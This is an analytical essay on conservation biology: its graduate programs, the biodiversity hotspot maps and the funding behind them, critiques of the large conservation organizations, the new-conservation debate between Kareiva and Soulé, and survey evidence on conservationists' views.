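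The best evidence on what such money achieved comes from a $2 million scheme to train people in both conservation and development. Thirty-six universities took part but only 11 received grants, so *Evaluating impacts on graduate education*, a University of Florida evaluation, could compare them with the rest. Between 1988 and 1993 the universities created 475 courses, seminars, internships and research projects, and graduate enrolment in the programs quadrupled to 683. Enrolment grew more at the universities with grants, which also built more links between disciplines and brought in more social scientists and humanities faculty.

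The grants seem to have mattered less for whether the teaching would last. Sixty per cent of the universities with grants made the curriculum a formal part of their offerings, but so did 47% of those without, which evidently wanted to teach the subject anyway. The first group had only 11 universities, so each one accounts for about nine percentage points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The funders may also have picked the universities that were already keenest.

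The University of Florida also had a program, which Kainer, Schmink and colleagues (2006) describe from the inside in *A Graduate Education Framework for Tropical Conservation and Development*. Set up in the 1980s, it offers a certificate rather than a degree. Students earn a master's or doctorate in a field such as zoology or anthropology while taking core courses taught jointly by natural and social scientists. They also run workshops and a weekly seminar, and practise skills such as communication and managing conflict. Between 1988 and 2005 the program awarded 248 year-long fellowships to 145 students from 27 countries, funded by the MacArthur, Hewlett and Moore foundations, among others. In 2000 the Ford Foundation and the state of Florida gave it a $4 million endowment. Kainer and colleagues report that biologists tend to regard it as a social science program, while social scientists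 complain that it is mostly about conservation.

Minnesota's program, founded in 1990, does grant degrees. According to the University of Minnesota's *Why study here?*, it draws on over 100 faculty members from 28 departments and offers joint degrees with the law school. The curriculum, set out in the university's *About the Program*, covers population biology and ecosystems, data analysis, and policymaking. Students can intern at outside agencies, and the program works with the state's natural resources department, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and The Nature Conservancy. Graduates look for work at these kinds of organizations.

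Other programs proved less durable. *A Case Study of the Program in Sustainable Development and Conservation Biology* (2003), published in the journal, was about the University of Maryland's program. That program is now not accepting applications, according to its catalogue entry, *Sustainable Development and Conservation Biology (CONS)*.

Wisconsin's graduates have gone to conservation charities, state and federal agencies, schools, consultancies and further study. But graduate training was slow to adapt to jobs like these. Kainer and colleagues cite surveys in which employers wanted skills in languages, negotiation, leadership and fundraising as well as biology. Blickley, Deiner and colleagues (2013) still saw a need for a *Graduate Student's Guide to Necessary Skills for Nonacademic Conservation Careers*. In *A view of the global conservation job market*, Lucas, Gora and Alonso (2017)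 criticized many programs and mentors for continuing to prepare students for academic careers, although many biology graduates were finding work outside academia.

### How ecologists and wildlife managers took to it

Critics called the field old wine in a new bottle and dismissed it as a fad that owed its success to fashionable ideas and short-lived funding. Meine also reports complaints that North American conservation biologists ignored the conservation traditions of other countries. Some of this criticism was professional rivalry, since a new field that claimed to do conservation properly implied that others had not.

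Academic biologists had more reason to take the newcomer seriously, because it arrived with theory they already respected. Island biogeography relates the number of species on an island to its size and isolation, and conservation biologists applied it to reserves surrounded by farmland. Population genetics supplied exact predictions. In the standard model, a population of effective size $N_e$ keeps a share

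$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

of its genetic variation after $t$ generations. Effective size means the size of an idealized population that would lose variation as fast as the real one does. At an effective size of 50, about 37% of the variation is left after 100 generations, and at 500 about 90% is left. A zoo director could plan a breeding programme with numbers like these, although the formula doesn't say whether the animals will survive without the lost variation.

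Pimm recalls the biologist Michael Gilpin remarking that population genetics was the only theory conservation had. Soulé had trained in that field, and it helped that well-known biologists such as Ehrlich and Diamond supported him from the start. The borrowed models impressed population geneticists, but they were also part of what conservation biology's critics disliked.

Hintzen and colleagues offer a rough measure of how ecologists responded. They analysed 32,104 articles published in 16 ecology and conservation journals between 2000 and 2014, and counted the citations among them. Of these citations, 23.3% of those in ecology articles went to conservation articles, whereas only 13.3% of those in conservation articles went to ecology articles. By this measure, ecologists drew on conservation biology more than conservation biologists drew on ecology. The first figure may be somewhat inflated,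 because two of the journals they classed as conservation turned out to resemble the ecology journals in content.

Relations with wildlife managers are harder to measure. According to its records, the Society for Conservation Biology gave one of its 1992 awards to The Wildlife Society, the managers' professional body. The award shows that the conservation biologists wanted good relations, but not what the managers thought. Minnesota's program is a better sign, since its three tracks are conservation science, wildlife management and fisheries.

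### A passion or a career

Meine reports that Ehrenfeld warned in 2000 that disciplines and organizations, as they become more structured, are liable to mistake expansion for progress in their missions. The strategic plan that the Society adopted in 2005 gives his warning some support. It calls for a marketing plan for the Society's "Products & Services" and for a consistent message across its "entire product line".

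A related worry is that people can now make a career in conservation biology without the passion it might once have required. Many of those at the 1978 conference had changed the direction of their careers to be there, whereas a student twenty years later could enroll at Minnesota just by applying. The worry is most convincing as a point about incentives. Kainer and colleagues report that young scientists feared universities would not reward time spent on practical problems, and that colleagues would see attempts to explain the importance of their research as advocacy. Given those incentives, even a passionate scientist could reasonably choose to write another paper instead of working on a practical problem.

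A field that relied on passion alone would mostly recruit people who could afford to work for little. *Training and Education for Tropical Conservation* (2003) describes broad agreement that trained conservationists are scarce, especially in the tropical countries that hold much of the world's biodiversity. About half of the students in Florida's program came from such countries, and many of them depended on its fellowships. Colleagues who regard the work as a job can also be valuable, because they have less at stake in what the research finds.

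The field kept changing after it had won academic respect. Hintzen and colleagues found that after 2005 its articles shifted markedly towards human behaviour, social factors and policy, and away from ecology. They suggest that researchers had come to see these subjects as critical to conservation's success, and may have come to doubt that current ecological theory was much use in practice. The field seems to have been adjusting to its mission more than protecting its prestige, though the evidence consists entirely of journal articles. Meine concedes that conservation biologists can't claim to have turned back the threats to life's diversity. The field's growth may still have helped, because nobody knows how much more diversity would have been lost without it.

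## How conservation organizations fund and steer the research

The Society for Conservation Biology had a budget of $1.44 million in 2004, far less than the large conservation organizations spend. *Gaps and Mismatches between Global Conservation Priorities and Spending* (Halpern, Pyke and colleagues, 2006) reports that The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, spent $793 million in its 2002 financial year, about half of it on buying land in the United States. The paper puts WWF's spending at roughly $300 million and Conservation International's at $65 million. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which also runs the Bronx Zoo, spent $26 million in its 2003 financial year.

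Organizations of this size spend only part of their money on research, but they have several ways to influence what conservation biologists study. They make grants and pass on money from governments and foundations to smaller groups. They employ scientists, pay for fellowships and share data. They support the field's professional society. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Annual Report 2005* (2005) lists The Nature Conservancy and WWF among its funders, and Conservation International, The Nature Conservancy and the Wildlife Conservation Society among the sponsors of that year's annual meeting. They also publish priority maps, which show donors and scientists where in the world to concentrate.

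### Biodiversity hotspots

The British ecologist Norman Myers proposed the best-known of these maps in 1988, starting with ten tropical forests that he called hotspots. A hotspot is a region with exceptionally many species that live nowhere else and exceptionally heavy habitat loss. Conservation International and the MacArthur Foundation adopted the idea in 1989 to guide where they spent money.

The standard definition of a hotspot comes from *Biodiversity hotspots for conservation priorities* (Myers, Mittermeier and colleagues, 2000), an article in *Nature*. A region had to have at least 1,500 endemic plant species, or 0.5% of the world's estimated 300,000, and to have lost at least 70% of its original vegetation. Twenty-five regions met both tests. Their remaining vegetation covered 2.1 million square kilometres, or 1.4% of the Earth's land, and was the only home left for 44% of all plant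 species and 35% of all mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian species.

The hotspot list appealed to donors, but it depends on where Myers and colleagues set their thresholds. The rainforests of the Queensland coast have about 1,200 endemic plants in less than 11,000 square kilometres. That is more per square kilometre than the Tropical Andes, which has the most endemic plants of any region. Queensland doesn't qualify because the test counts species without adjusting for area, which favours large regions. Myers and colleagues acknowledged that they could have divided the Andes and other big hotspots into many small ones, but thought this would complicate the assessment and make the strategy less focused. Those reasons support using the list to raise money more than they support using it to describe where species live.

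They also defended the 70% threshold by saying that a 60% threshold would admit hardly any more regions, whereas a 90% threshold would exclude 11. The figure of 11 seems to be a mistake. Their table lists 11 regions that have lost at least 90% of their vegetation, so a 90% threshold would keep those 11 and exclude the other 14.

The data were uneven, and many of the figures came from the best judgement of more than 100 specialists. Myers and colleagues replied that if they refused to evaluate a region for lack of good data, it would be passed over. This is Soulé's argument for acting before the evidence is complete, applied worldwide. But Myers and colleagues applied it inconsistently, leaving out the Ethiopian Highlands, Taiwan and several other promising areas because scientists hadn't documented them well enough. In his chapter of Sodhi and Ehrlich, Thomas Brooks of Conservation International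 concedes that nobody can replicate specialists' estimates of this kind, but says that later tests found them accurate.

A map based on plants also protects animals only where both are concentrated in the same places. Vertebrates played no part in the selection. They match the plants well in Madagascar, but 1.9% of the world's plant species and only 0.2% of its vertebrate species are found only in the Cape region of South Africa. Invertebrates, which probably make up at least 95% of all species, aren't in the analysis because most of them are unknown.

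Most surprisingly, neither test includes cost, even though Myers and colleagues said their key question was how to protect the most species per dollar. Suppose it would cost $5 million to protect a region with 2,000 endemic plants and $40 million to protect one with 4,000. The second region ranks higher by species count, but spending on the first would protect 400 species per million dollars, compared with 100 for the second.

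### The money behind the hotspots

Myers and colleagues ended their article by asking for $20 million a year for each hotspot for five years, or $500 million a year in total. That was 12.5 times the average annual rate over the previous decade, when donors had spent about $400 million on the strategy. Three of the five authors worked for Conservation International, which was already using the scheme. One of the three, Russell Mittermeier, also appears on the list of consulted specialists for 15 of the 25 hotspots. The Mexican company CEMEX provided major funding. The article discloses all this, and none of it makes the figures wrong, but the article is not an independent opinion on whether hotspots deserved the money.

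According to Brooks, Myers estimated in 2003 that the hotspot idea had directed $750 million in funding over 15 years. Brooks also mentions the $150 million Critical Ecosystem Partnership Fund, whose backers include the World Bank and the government of Japan, and the $100 million Global Conservation Fund. *A Challenge to Conservationists*, by the anthropologist Mac Chapin (2004), reports that the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave Conservation International $261.2 million for science-focused work in hotspots and tropical wilderness areas. That gift included the money for the Global Conservation Fund, $121.2 million for the organization's own Center for Biodiversity Conservation, and $40 million for scientific field stations. Biologists who wanted to work at one of those stations had a strong reason to study the forest around it.

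Brooks puts the cost of drawing up priority maps in the low millions of dollars, mostly for staff time, and calls the benefits large. The $750 million doesn't prove that the benefits are large, because some donors would have given to Madagascar or the Philippines anyway and called it hotspot money. The hotspot scheme certainly influenced scientists. Its *Nature* paper was the most cited paper in ecology and environmental science in the decade before 2005.

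The list has since grown to 36 hotspots, according to Re:wild's *Biodiversity Hotspots*, and their remaining vegetation covers 2.39% of the world's land. Myers and colleagues called their plan a "silver bullet", in contrast to the scattergun approach of most conservation, but each addition makes it a little less focused.

### Rival maps

Other organizations drew their own maps. WWF's Global 200 was a set of ecoregions chosen partly to represent every major habitat type. BirdLife International, a partnership of national bird charities, mapped the places where birds with small ranges live. Brooks counts nine global schemes and sorts them by irreplaceability, which is the lack of other places where the same species could be saved, and vulnerability, which is how soon the chance to save them will be gone.

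Hotspots score high on both irreplaceability and vulnerability. Three of the other schemes, including the "last of the wild", give priority to places that people have barely damaged, and four, including the Global 200, don't use vulnerability as a criterion. The Philippines has 3% of its original vegetation left, so delaying protection there could cause extinctions. New Guinea has about 15,000 endemic plants, at least three-quarters of its vegetation and fewer than five people per square kilometre, so a government could probably protect far more forest there with far less conflict. Which is the better investment depends on costs, politics and how much risk the donor will accept, so biologists can't settle the disagreement just by collecting more data on species.

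The maps differ greatly in how much land they cover. Halpern and colleagues found that WWF's priority areas cover 40.2% of the world's land, Conservation International's 13.4% (including its wilderness areas) and BirdLife's 7%. Only 3.3% is on all three maps. Priority areas as large as WWF's give donors little help in deciding where to send money.

Some critics, including people inside the organizations, told Chapin that the maps were marketing with some science for decoration. He thought they were part marketing and part science. He quotes a WWF document that tells staff to develop a "bold, engaging, and ambitious vision" for each ecoregion to arouse support. Thomas McShane of WWF International said that organizations competing for donors end up "making claims based on little more than theory". An organization that needs to stand out has a reason to publish its own map even if a rival's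 is just as good.

### Did spending follow the maps?

Halpern and colleagues set out to check whether WWF, Conservation International and BirdLife followed the spending priorities they recommended to others. They couldn't, because none of the three had a way of tracking what it spent in each country.

The researchers instead looked at five other bodies: The Nature Conservancy, the Wildlife Conservation Society, the World Conservation Union, the World Bank and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. Together these had spent about $1.5 billion in one year, 51% of it in the United States. The researchers compared the spending in each country with the area of its land on the priority maps. Countries with land on all three maps received on average 16 times as much as countries with no land on any of them, or about six times as much without the United States.

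But among countries in general, the amount of priority land explained only between 2% and 6% of the variation in spending, depending on the map. Without the United States, the figure rose to between 24% and 32%, but it fell to 8% or less when the researchers adjusted for the size of each country's economy. Brazil, Indonesia, Australia and Peru received less money than their priority land would suggest.

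Halpern and colleagues concluded that the maps had little effect on how organizations divided money among countries with priority land. This may be too pessimistic, because the analysis leaves out about $600 million spent by the three organizations that drew the maps and presumably favored them most. The other five also had constraints. The World Bank mostly can't fund rich countries such as Australia, and The Nature Conservancy didn't work in Africa. But big countries tend to have more priority land and to attract more money for unrelated reasons, so even the 32% may partly reflect country size.

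The University of Michigan's *Study identifies priorities for improving global conservation funding* describes a later analysis in which the accounting problem persisted. It left out about $1 billion of spending by nongovernmental organizations because their reports lacked detail. It also found that national governments spent $14.5 billion, 94% of it in richer countries. Nongovernmental organizations therefore matter most in poorer countries, where there is little government money and nobody could say exactly how much these organizations spent.

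Researchers were also slow to follow priorities. *Conservation science* (2006), a review of two decades of published research, found that biologists had neglected amphibians compared with less threatened groups, and had paid too little attention to invasive species and to deserts, tundra and the sea. These gaps had narrowed only slightly since 1984. In *Conservation biology and real-world conservation* (2006), John Robinson, who had just served as president of the Society for Conservation Biology, urged researchers to organize their work around policies and public debates. Pressure to direct research towards practical needs therefore also came from within the profession.

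### The Smith fellowships

The spending study had six authors, all supported by the David H. Smith fellowships, which The Nature Conservancy originally ran. Smith, a pioneer in medicine, founded the program in 1998 with a grant to the Conservancy. Over six years it supported 34 postdoctoral fellows, each with a mentor from the Conservancy's staff. The Society for Conservation Biology took over the program in 2005, starting with the 2006 fellows, and Smith's Cedar Tree Foundation continued to fund it.

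Fellows design their own projects, but they work with both an academic mentor and a mentor in the field, and the program expects them to choose urgent conservation problems. This steers research fairly gently, since a young ecologist can still pick the question, though she will probably pick one that interests a land manager. She will also finish with contacts outside the university, which partly answers the complaint that graduate programs prepared students only for academic careers.

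An organization that pays for fellowships may also get researchers who hesitate to criticize it. The spending study is some evidence against this. The fellows told the largest conservation organizations to stop paying for new priority maps until they could track their own spending, and the Conservancy gave the fellows the financial data and maps they needed. But the Conservancy had no global map of its own to defend, so the study was a weak test of its tolerance for criticism.

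### Chapin's challenge

In June 2003, staff from several foundations met in South Dakota and discussed complaints that WWF, Conservation International and The Nature Conservancy were excluding indigenous peoples from programs on their own land. The Ford Foundation commissioned two studies, one of relations with these communities and one of the organizations' finances. Chapin, who had worked with indigenous peoples for more than 35 years, wanted the findings made public and published his essay in the magazine *World Watch* in 2004.

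Chapin described a failed alliance between conservationists and indigenous peoples. In 1989 a federation of indigenous organizations from the Amazon asked conservationists to work with them directly, and for some years donors paid for projects that combined conservation with development. Most did badly. Some grew crops without a plan for selling them, and others offered parks and management plans that local people didn't want. Chapin blamed the conservation organizations for designing the projects themselves. Katrina Brandon of The Nature Conservancy and two colleagues argued that the idea itself was flawed, because people can't preserve everything by using it and conservation has to rest on biology. The projects could have failed for both reasons.

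Chapin thought the organizations were now using science to justify setting the agenda alone. A biologist at Conservation International who worked with the Kayapó people in Brazil told him, "Quite frankly, I don't care what the Indians want." Chapin believed this was the prevalent attitude in the large organizations, but his evidence was mostly conversations with people he didn't name.

His figures on money are easier to assess. Between 1998 and 2002, the combined revenue of The Nature Conservancy, Conservation International and WWF's US branch doubled from $635 million to $1.28 billion, while conservation funding as a whole was shrinking. Much of the new money came from governments. WWF had once refused to let the US Agency for International Development pay for more than half of any project, but a senior WWF official told him that "somewhere along the line we stopped asking questions," and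 the agency's share later reached 80% or 90% of the funding for some projects.

Government agencies also gave the large organizations money to pass on to local groups. Chapin called the large organizations gatekeepers, because a local group had to satisfy both the agency's conditions and the organization's. He thought most of the money never reached the local groups.

Companies were the other new source of funding. The Nature Conservancy had about 1,900 corporate sponsors, which gave it $225 million in 2002. Conservation International listed more than 250, but they gave only about $9 million in 2003, so the Moore Foundation had far more influence there than any company. Donors to the three organizations included ExxonMobil, Shell and Monsanto. WWF said in its defence that it chose partners with good records, and worked with companies that had poor ones only where there was a real chance of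 change. Chapin replied that in 2003 Oxfam America was supporting an indigenous group in the Amazon against ChevronTexaco while the conservation organizations were taking the company's money. That example is about campaigning, but the incentive to keep a sponsor could also discourage an organization from studying the damage around that sponsor's oil wells.

The essay drew more letters than anything the magazine had published since its launch in 1988, according to Chris Flavin's *A challenge to conservationists*, which introduced the replies. All three organizations replied. Seligmann, in *From Conservation International*, called the essay "fraught with errors and unsubstantiated assertions". He pointed out that Conservation International had adopted a policy on indigenous peoples in 1996, and that since 1992 it had helped the Kayapó replace uncontrolled logging with other income and protect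 their 28-million-acre territory. This is a substantial answer, but the biologist could still be right, since an organization can help people without caring much about what they want. Roberts, in *From the World Wildlife Fund (WWF)*, also complained of exaggerations and inaccuracies, but shared Chapin's broader concerns and promised to re-evaluate WWF's policy and enforce it better. WWF did publish a review in 2007 and later reissued its principles.

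Other responses to the essay were just as divided. Farias, in *From the Ford Foundation*, said that it contained factual errors and misrepresented donors' actions, even though Ford had commissioned the studies behind it. Adamson, in *From the First Nations Development Institute*, thanked the magazine for its courage and said that no conservation organization could honestly deny that the displacement of indigenous peoples from protected areas was being heavily debated.

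In a letter titled *Conservationists*, Bates made a point about research that Chapin and the first replies had missed. He wrote that the organizations' science mostly consisted of gathering enough information to argue for protecting a region, and then monitoring its large animals. He wanted them to do more to build up science in the countries where most species live. In 2005, only about one in nine of the Society's members came from developing countries, which suggests how much there was to do. The Society met in Brasília that year, with Conservation International as a major sponsor, and more than half of the 1,600 participants came from lower-income countries. A conference lets scientists from these countries present their work, but Bates was asking for longer-lasting and more expensive support.

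### Scientists on the staff

An organization that employs its own scientists can choose their questions directly and leave their results unpublished. According to RealClimate (2008), a blog written by climate scientists, scientists at The Nature Conservancy did not necessarily publish their work. This is often harmless, because a manager deciding when to burn a prairie needs an answer more than a journal article. But outsiders can't check unpublished work or tell whether the published results are typical.

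Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) does more to expose its research to outside criticism. It has over a million members, more than 200 nature reserves and about 60 permanent scientists. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* (Gregory, Bridle and Wilson, 2024), written by two of these scientists and a university colleague, describes how the RSPB's scientists try to stay independent. They publish in peer-reviewed journals, present their findings at conferences, supervise doctoral students and sit on editorial boards, and some hold honorary university posts. Within the organization, they are supposed to act as "critical friends" who report inconvenient evidence to the people running campaigns and reserves.

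These arrangements give the scientists a reputation outside the RSPB that they would put at risk by slanting a result. The arrangements have less effect on the choice of questions, which follows the organization's needs. Gregory and colleagues admit that the scientists sometimes find themselves speaking as advocates for their employer, and that this puts both their own reputation and the RSPB's at risk. They think the risk is worth taking because findings reach the people who can use them much faster, and they credit the arrangement with helping to bring back the bittern and the cirl bunting in Britain.

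In another of their examples, RSPB scientists and others assessed two European Union laws on birds and habitats and found that the laws protected their target species and sites very effectively. Campaigners then used the research to defend the laws against attempts to weaken them. This example is harder to judge because the finding, which may well be correct, was also the one the RSPB needed. A better test of the scientists' independence would be a case in which they found that a favourite policy had failed and the organization dropped it.

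## The dispute over whether conservation should serve nature or people

Peter Kareiva, who became the best-known critic of Soulé's vision for the field, at first shared it. In the early 1990s he testified for environmentalists who were suing to stop logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the spotted owl nests. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (2015) recounts that loggers sat quietly at the back of the courtroom, many with children on their laps, holding placards that read "You care more about owls than my children." Kareiva's testimony helped protect the owl, but he kept thinking about the loggers. He had also done fieldwork on Mount St. Helens a few years after it erupted, where watching life return to the lava made him wonder whether nature was as fragile as his colleagues said. In 2002 he became chief scientist of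 The Nature Conservancy.

Ten years later Kareiva and Michelle Marvier, an ecologist at Santa Clara University, published *What Is Conservation Science?* in *BioScience*, where Soulé's founding article had appeared. They accepted that Soulé's claims about how nature works were still true, but thought other claims now mattered more. They offered five factual claims of their own and five statements of what conservationists should do. Their position became known as new conservation. Critics accused them of presenting values as science, while Kareiva accused conservation biologists of rejecting findings that didn't suit their values.

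### What the new conservationists said about the world

Kareiva and Marvier's first factual claim was that nature untouched by people doesn't exist. Arctic whales carry pesticides in their flesh, human activities produce 60% of the fixed nitrogen deposited on land each year, and people once farmed and settled even the supposedly virgin rainforests. *What is the future of conservation?* (Doak, Bakker and colleagues, 2014) replied that conservationists had long known this, and that they protected wild places because these usually hold far more species than city parks and plantations do. Knowing that people have altered every place doesn't settle which places to protect, and on this point the two sides were closer than they sounded. Kareiva and Marvier agreed that a large, mature forest is worth more to conservation than a plantation.

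The second claim in dispute was that nature often recovers from severe damage. When people cleared nearly all of Puerto Rico's forest, the usual formula relating habitat area to number of species predicted that only one or two species of forest bird would survive. Almost all the forest bird species survived, because many took refuge in coffee plantations and the forest grew back. Bikini Atoll, where the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1954, now has more species of coral than before the explosion. These examples show that recovery can happen. Kareiva and Marvier cited a 2009 review to support the claim that it often does, but gave none of the review's figures.

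A higher count at Bikini also doesn't mean that the original corals came back. Kareiva later drew attention to a study of 100 local communities of species around the world. The researchers had expected the number of species to be falling, but they found no systematic fall, although the mix of species had changed a great deal. Two people could accept every figure in the study and still disagree about whether it shows resilience or loss, if one cares about the number of species in a woodlot and the other cares about the species that used to live there.

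Kareiva and Marvier acknowledged in their *BioScience* article that recovery begins only after people stop doing the damage, and that some ecosystems won't recover on any timescale relevant to humans. They had been less careful in a magazine essay, *Conservation in the Anthropocene*, where Kareiva, Marvier and Lalasz (2012) claimed that nature can recover rapidly from even the most powerful human disturbances. Doak and colleagues called this scientifically unsupportable and gave extinction and climate change as examples of virtually irreversible harm. Doak and colleagues were right about the essay, but Kareiva and Marvier had already conceded much of the point in the *BioScience* article.

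Kareiva and Marvier also thought that conservation was losing public support. They cited a Gallup question that asked whether the environment or economic growth should take priority. In September 1984, 61% of Americans chose the environment, but in March 2011 only 36% did. Doak and colleagues answered with surveys from 1993 to 2010, which showed a recent decline in membership in environmental groups but not in willingness to accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. Soulé cited a poll in which 95% of American voters wanted the government to keep supporting national parks. All these polls could be accurate, because people can support parks and still put economic growth first when they have to choose. Gallup's question is the most relevant to political will, but Kareiva and Marvier gave only two results from it. The second came soon after a deep recession, so the fall may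 partly reflect the economy.

### What counts as success

Soulé had listed his values openly. Kareiva and Marvier said they would instead offer "practical statements of what conservation should do in order to succeed". They argued that conservationists should work in landscapes people have altered, win public support, cooperate with corporations, try to maximize conservation and economic objectives together, and respect human rights and fairness.

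Whether this advice is practical depends on what success means. If success means only saving species, the claim that conservation is likely to succeed only by pursuing economic goals too is about cause and effect, and a well-guarded reserve that saved its species without making anyone better off would be evidence against it. If success also means making people better off, the claim is true by definition. Kareiva and Marvier used both meanings. They defended fighting poverty as a means to conservation, which needs people to embrace its mission, but they also made human well-being a key goal of the field. In the statement about human rights, the most openly moral of the five, they called it simply unacceptable that the people pushed off their land for conservation are overwhelmingly poor and politically marginalized.

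The goal of maximizing two things together also leaves open how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose a government has three plans for a valley. The first saves 90 species and earns local people $1 million a year, the second saves 60 species and earns them $5 million, and the third saves 50 species and earns them $4 million. Analysts can discard the third plan, because the second is better on both counts. But choosing the first over the second means giving up $4 million a year to save 30 more species, or about $133,000 a year per species. Ecologists and economists can calculate that price, but they can't show whether it is worth paying. Kareiva and Marvier admitted that there may be trade-offs and argued that good planning can make them smaller. That is true when planners have overlooked an option like the second plan.

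### The critics and the replies to them

In *The "New Conservation"*, an editorial in *Conservation Biology*, Soulé (2013) said the movement did not deserve to be called conservation. He thought its goal was to replace protecting biodiversity with economic growth or humanitarian work. He also asked whether donors who gave to The Nature Conservancy to help wild creatures would want their money spent on economic development.

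Soulé's main factual objection was that there is no evidence that richer people treat nature more kindly, although new conservationists expect people to care more about nature as they grow richer. People's ecological footprints grow roughly in proportion to their consumption, and rich countries that protect their own forests do so at the expense of forests elsewhere. Kareiva and Marvier had cited research that found greater environmental concern in wealthier countries overall, though concern was flat or falling in some rich ones, such as Japan and Germany. Both claims could be right, since people whose incomes rise may worry more about rainforests and also eat more beef. Soulé's point matters more for policy, because consumption clears forests even when consumers care about them.

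Soulé also argued that ecosystems with more species are more productive and stable, and that landscapes designed for people would have no room for the lions, bears and sharks that help regulate them. *The "New Conservation's" Surrender to Development* (Miller, Soulé and Terborgh, 2013) added that losing species raises the chance of catastrophic disease. If these claims are right, people have selfish reasons to keep ecosystems diverse, and a new conservationist could accept the evidence and protect the same places. Soulé went much further than this evidence when he predicted that new conservation would hasten global ecological collapse and wipe out thousands of kinds of plants and animals. He didn't estimate how much land or money it would take away from nature reserves.

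Doak and colleagues' more damaging objection was that there was essentially no rigorous support for the idea that protecting nature's services to people would also save biodiversity. A manager who wants only clean water has no reason to keep species that the water doesn't depend on. They also noted that people have badly managed even valuable resources such as fisheries, so usefulness doesn't guarantee protection.

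Their other replies mostly disputed the new conservationists' picture of the field. They wrote that conservation has served people for at least a century, and that only 17% of the American federal land with some conservation role is wilderness. That figure reflects government policy more than what conservation biologists wanted. They also cited studies concluding that species loss would have been far greater without conservation, which is a good answer to the charge that conservation has failed. They thought a solution can rarely maximize both profit and ecological benefit, and they doubted that self-interest moves people as much as new conservationists assume, because moral appeals helped win support for laws such as the Endangered Species Act.

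Doak and colleagues accused the new conservationists of putting human welfare first "under the guise of scientific objectivity". The accusation is fair when applied to the word "succeed". Doak and colleagues admitted that their own belief in protecting nature for its own sake was a value, and asked everyone to be clear about where the science stops. But they also described new conservation as aiming to benefit only people, which fits the magazine essay better than the *BioScience* article. The essay proposed enhancing the natural systems that help the most people "instead of pursuing the protection of biodiversity for biodiversity's sake". In the article, Kareiva and Marvier wrote that they did not want to undermine ethical motives for conservation and that many parks were working well.

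Greenwald, Dellasala and Terborgh (2013) said in *Nothing New in Kareiva and Marvier* that the new conservationists had also misrepresented both Soulé's founding article and the field.

Kareiva (2014), in *New Conservation*, tried to ease the dispute. He wrote that Soulé had inspired him to enter the field, corrected what he called misimpressions and said that the two camps had much in common. He also admitted that some of the new strategies were unproven, a considerable concession given that two years earlier he had written that conservation was likely to succeed "only" by seeking economic gains as well. The new conservationists also denied that society has to choose between nature and people. For example, better toilets prevent disease and, in coastal towns in the Caribbean, could also reduce the sewage that kills coral reefs. This is a good example, but people can support better toilets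 without a new philosophy of conservation. The disagreement is about cases such as dams and plantations, where people gain and other species lose.

Kareiva himself accused reviewers of bias. He told Issues in Science and Technology that in thirty years as a journal editor he had seen reviewers attack any paper that reported good news, whereas "an article that confirms doom is never critiqued". He recalled a paper from about 1994 that contradicted the belief that certain migratory warblers were declining. Reviewers treated it viciously, he said, because they feared it would weaken the case against tropical deforestation. An editor is well placed to notice such a pattern, but Kareiva was also a party to the dispute, and a few remembered cases can't show how common the problem is.

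### A call for peace and a survey

By then the argument had become personal. In 2013 Soulé, E. O. Wilson and others wrote to the president of The Nature Conservancy to complain that Kareiva's views were "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". A year later Pimm compared Kareiva to a prostitute serving industry.

In November 2014, Heather Tallis and Jane Lubchenco published *A call for inclusive conservation* in *Nature*, asking both sides to stop fighting. Its 238 co-signatories included Marvier and Paul Ehrlich, Soulé's old supervisor, but not Soulé or Kareiva. Tallis and Lubchenco complained that a few voices, nearly all male, had dominated the debate and that the fighting was holding back funding. They wanted conservationists to accept every reason for protecting nature and to use whichever one suits the audience. This is sensible advice about persuasion, but it is less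 help when those reasons favour protecting different places, and they conceded that no decision would serve all values equally.

The call for other voices led researchers to ask what conservationists in general think. Holmes, Sandbrook and Fisher (2017), in *Understanding conservationists' perspectives on the new-conservation debate*, found a view almost absent from the published arguments. Its supporters want conservation to benefit people but oppose links with corporations and capitalism, so they don't fit easily on either Soulé's side or Kareiva's.

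The same researchers and two others then ran a much larger survey, reported in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019). They asked 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries how far they agreed with 38 statements. They used part of the data to look for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, then tested the resulting pattern on responses they had held back. They found three dimensions: "people-centred conservation", which concerns the role of people as participants; "science-led ecocentrism", which concerns the role of science in conserving species and ecosystems; and "conservation through capitalism", which concerns corporations and markets.

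The respondents formed a single cluster, not the two that would be expected if the field had split into two camps. Only 5.4% opposed people-centred conservation and 2.3% opposed science-led ecocentrism, so most favoured both sides of the apparent dispute between Soulé and Kareiva. Conservation through capitalism was more divisive, with 28.1% against it. Respondents also disagreed about whether it is acceptable to displace people to create protected areas, whether conservation needs strict protected areas, and whether pristine nature exists. The disagreement over pristine nature is hard to reconcile with the claim by Doak and colleagues that conservationists settled that question long ago.

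The survey may make the field look more united than it is. Sandbrook and colleagues point out that respondents didn't have to choose between biodiversity and human development, so they could endorse both without saying which they would put first when the two conflict. They also recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so the sample contains too many highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries. This matters because respondents from Africa, Asia and South and Central America, where most biodiversity is, tended to favour people-centred conservation more, and science-led ecocentrism less, than respondents from Europe, North America and Oceania did.

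### Half-Earth and the 30% target

In *Half-Earth* (2016), Wilson proposed setting aside half of the planet's surface for nature, which requires a choice that the survey did not. He argued that protecting half would save about 85% of species. The figure comes from the species-area relationship, $S = cA^z$, where $S$ is the number of species, $A$ is the area, and $c$ and $z$ are constants. With a typical $z$ of 0.25, keeping half the area keeps $0.5^{0.25}$, or about 84%, of the species. Keeping 30% would keep about 74%.

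The calculation assumes that species can't live outside the reserves, but Puerto Rico's birds show that this can be wrong. It also ignores where the reserves are, although protecting a half of the Earth chosen for its rare species would save more species than protecting a half chosen because it's cheap. Most importantly, the formula doesn't single out 50%. Each additional piece of land saves a few more species, and someone has to decide when protecting more is no longer worth it.

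Much of that burden would fall on people who live on the land. In 2019 Judith Schleicher and colleagues estimated that protecting half of every ecoregion would cover places where more than one billion people live. Kareiva and Marvier had already warned that moving people off their land can also harm the land. When managers banned grazing in India's Keoladeo Ghana National Park, habitat quality declined seriously.

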